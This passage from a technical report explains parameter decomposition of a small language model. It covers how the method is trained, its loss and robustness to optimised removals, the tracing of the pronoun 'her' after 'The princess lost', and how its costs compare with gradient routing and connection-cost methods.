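| Remainder | The squared size of Δ | 10,000,000 |

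The reconstruction terms measure changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. An optimiser finds damaging values of r by adjusting them three times per training step in the direction that increases this divergence.

The importance and frequency terms both depend on s = Σ|g|ᵖ, which adds up a piece's importance over all the positions in a batch. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings s closer to a simple count of the positions where the piece matters. Up to a constant, the two penalties for a piece are

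importance: s

frequency: s · log₂(1 + s)

Without the frequency penalty, one piece could do two unrelated jobs and be penalized no more than two separate pieces. For example, a piece that is fully important at eight positions has an importance penalty of 8, the same total as two pieces that are each fully important at four. The frequency penalty is 25.4 for the single piece but 18.6 in total for the two, so it encourages training to split the jobs between them.

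### How well the pieces reproduce the model

On average, 205 pieces, about 2% of those in use, had an importance above zero at each position. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text with different pieces in place. They also reported how much of the original training compute the model had used when it first reached the same loss.

| Pieces in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
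|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, without Δ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant pieces reduced at random | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The pieces together nearly reproduce the original model, an advantage over the sparse autoencoders used on HRM, where the conversion into features may itself have caused most of the damage. Keeping only the important pieces damages the model more, raising the loss by 0.23, so the model gives the correct next token about a fifth less probability on a typical prediction. The damage looks worse when measured in training compute, because the last small improvements of a language model take most of its training.

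Removals optimised to do damage are still a problem. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation and 25.3 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so removing some combinations of "unimportant" pieces makes the model put high probability on the wrong tokens.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should withstand every such attack. A network may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise, which normally cancels out. An optimiser can selectively remove the circuits whose noise is negative, so that the remaining noise adds up, even though none of these circuits has a real role in the answer. The researchers have no precise rule for how much robustness is enough, but they think their decomposition should be substantially more robust than it is.

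There is better evidence that the pieces aren't arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to the method from half to four times the original number, and it always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, by a stricter count. The other decomposition methods they tested, which describe activations with a large set of features, used more features whenever more were available.

### Tracing "her" to its pieces

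Given "The princess lost", the model assigns "her" a probability of 58.6%. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the pieces responsible by keeping all the pieces fixed and training new importance values for this prediction alone. They did this once with damaging removals and once without, and got very different results.

| Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with the others removed | Probability of "her" under damaging partial removals |
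|---|---|---|
| 150, found with damaging removals | 100% | 44.3% |
| 6, found without them | 89.5% | Below 0.05% |

The six pieces form two paths. One starts at "princess", where two pieces in the first layer's feed-forward block respond to words associated with women, among other things. Two attention pieces in the last layer carry this information to the position of "lost". When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the last piece on this path from the full model, the model's top prediction changed to "his". The other path starts at "lost", where two feed-forward pieces in the third layer respond to the verb and make an object pronoun more likely.

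These six pieces are only part of the model's mechanism for choosing the pronoun. They are sufficient for "her", and predict it with more confidence than the whole model does. But restoring some of the pieces that favour other words, in an unfavourable combination, almost eliminates "her". The full model contains all of these pieces, so it must also have ways of counteracting the ones that favour other words, which the six-piece description leaves out. The prediction is much more robust with the 150 pieces, though not completely.

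A similar prompt about a prince gave 160 pieces, 95 of which were also in the princess set at the same positions. The shared pieces include the path from the verb but not the one that carries femaleness. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran the princess prompt with only the six pieces most important for the prince prompt, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the male pronoun may be the default unless something contradicts it.

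The pieces also span multiple attention heads. One piece in the second layer helps the model attend to recent tokens in several heads, and removing it weakened this behaviour far more than removing any other piece tested in that layer. Ablating one head at a time would have revealed only a fraction of this mechanism in each. A similar spread across heads may be why Wu and colleagues couldn't control the name-position signal in GPT-2 small from a single head.

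### What each method costs

The three methods have costs of different kinds. The table gives the best available measure of each.

| Method | Lost performance | Extra work | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection cost | 0.8% to 12.5% of return when modules first appear | 17% more training time | Two hidden layers of 32 units |
| Gradient routing | Loss on ordinary text up by 0.03 after removal and retraining | Labels for some of the data, and a choice of units | 700 million parameters |
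| Parameter decomposition | None in the original model; loss up by 0.23 with only the important pieces | A large second network to train | 67 million parameters |

Parameter decomposition requires by far the most compute for its scale. Based on its published dimensions, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. It trained on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the original model. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so this network alone needed about twice the compute of the original training, not counting the repeated runs of the model with reduced pieces.

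Gradient routing has reached the largest scale, but someone has to decide in advance what to separate. It is therefore more useful for engineering a removable part than for finding out how an ordinary network is organised. The connection cost needs no labels, but it changes the network it is meant to explain. For example, ordinary training would not have produced an agent that ignores obstacles because attending to them requires long connections.

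### Are the pieces sub-policies?

Most single pieces are too small to be sub-policies. A rank-one piece usually contributes a little to many predictions, and it took 150 of them to account for one word.

Bushnaq and colleagues came closest to isolating a sub-policy when they edited a piece by hand. They found six pieces in the third layer that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley face, but hardly ever to the same character elsewhere. After they changed the output of one of these pieces, the model tended to complete every emoticon as a surprised face.

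They compared this manual edit with LoRA, a low-rank fine-tuning method. Fine-tuning on ten examples changed the surrounding text less than the manual edit did, but changed the model's predictions on other text more. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did better than the manual edit on both measures. The manual edit is fairly selective but not unusually precise. Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces devoted to them.

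A larger behaviour would have to be a group of pieces that work together across several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues have an algorithm that groups pieces which tend to be important at the same time, but they didn't tune it carefully and rarely used its groups in their analysis. The algorithm also compares pieces only at the same position in the text, so it would miss a mechanism that detects something at one word and uses it at another, as the path from "princess" to "lost" does. A goal that guides an agent over many steps would pose the same problem.

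One could test whether such groups can recover a sub-policy by decomposing a network whose parts are already known, such as the agent with a Diamond expert and a Ghost expert. If the method works, it should separate the pieces into two groups without using any information about the experts, and removing one group should stop the agent from seeking one square while it still finds the other.
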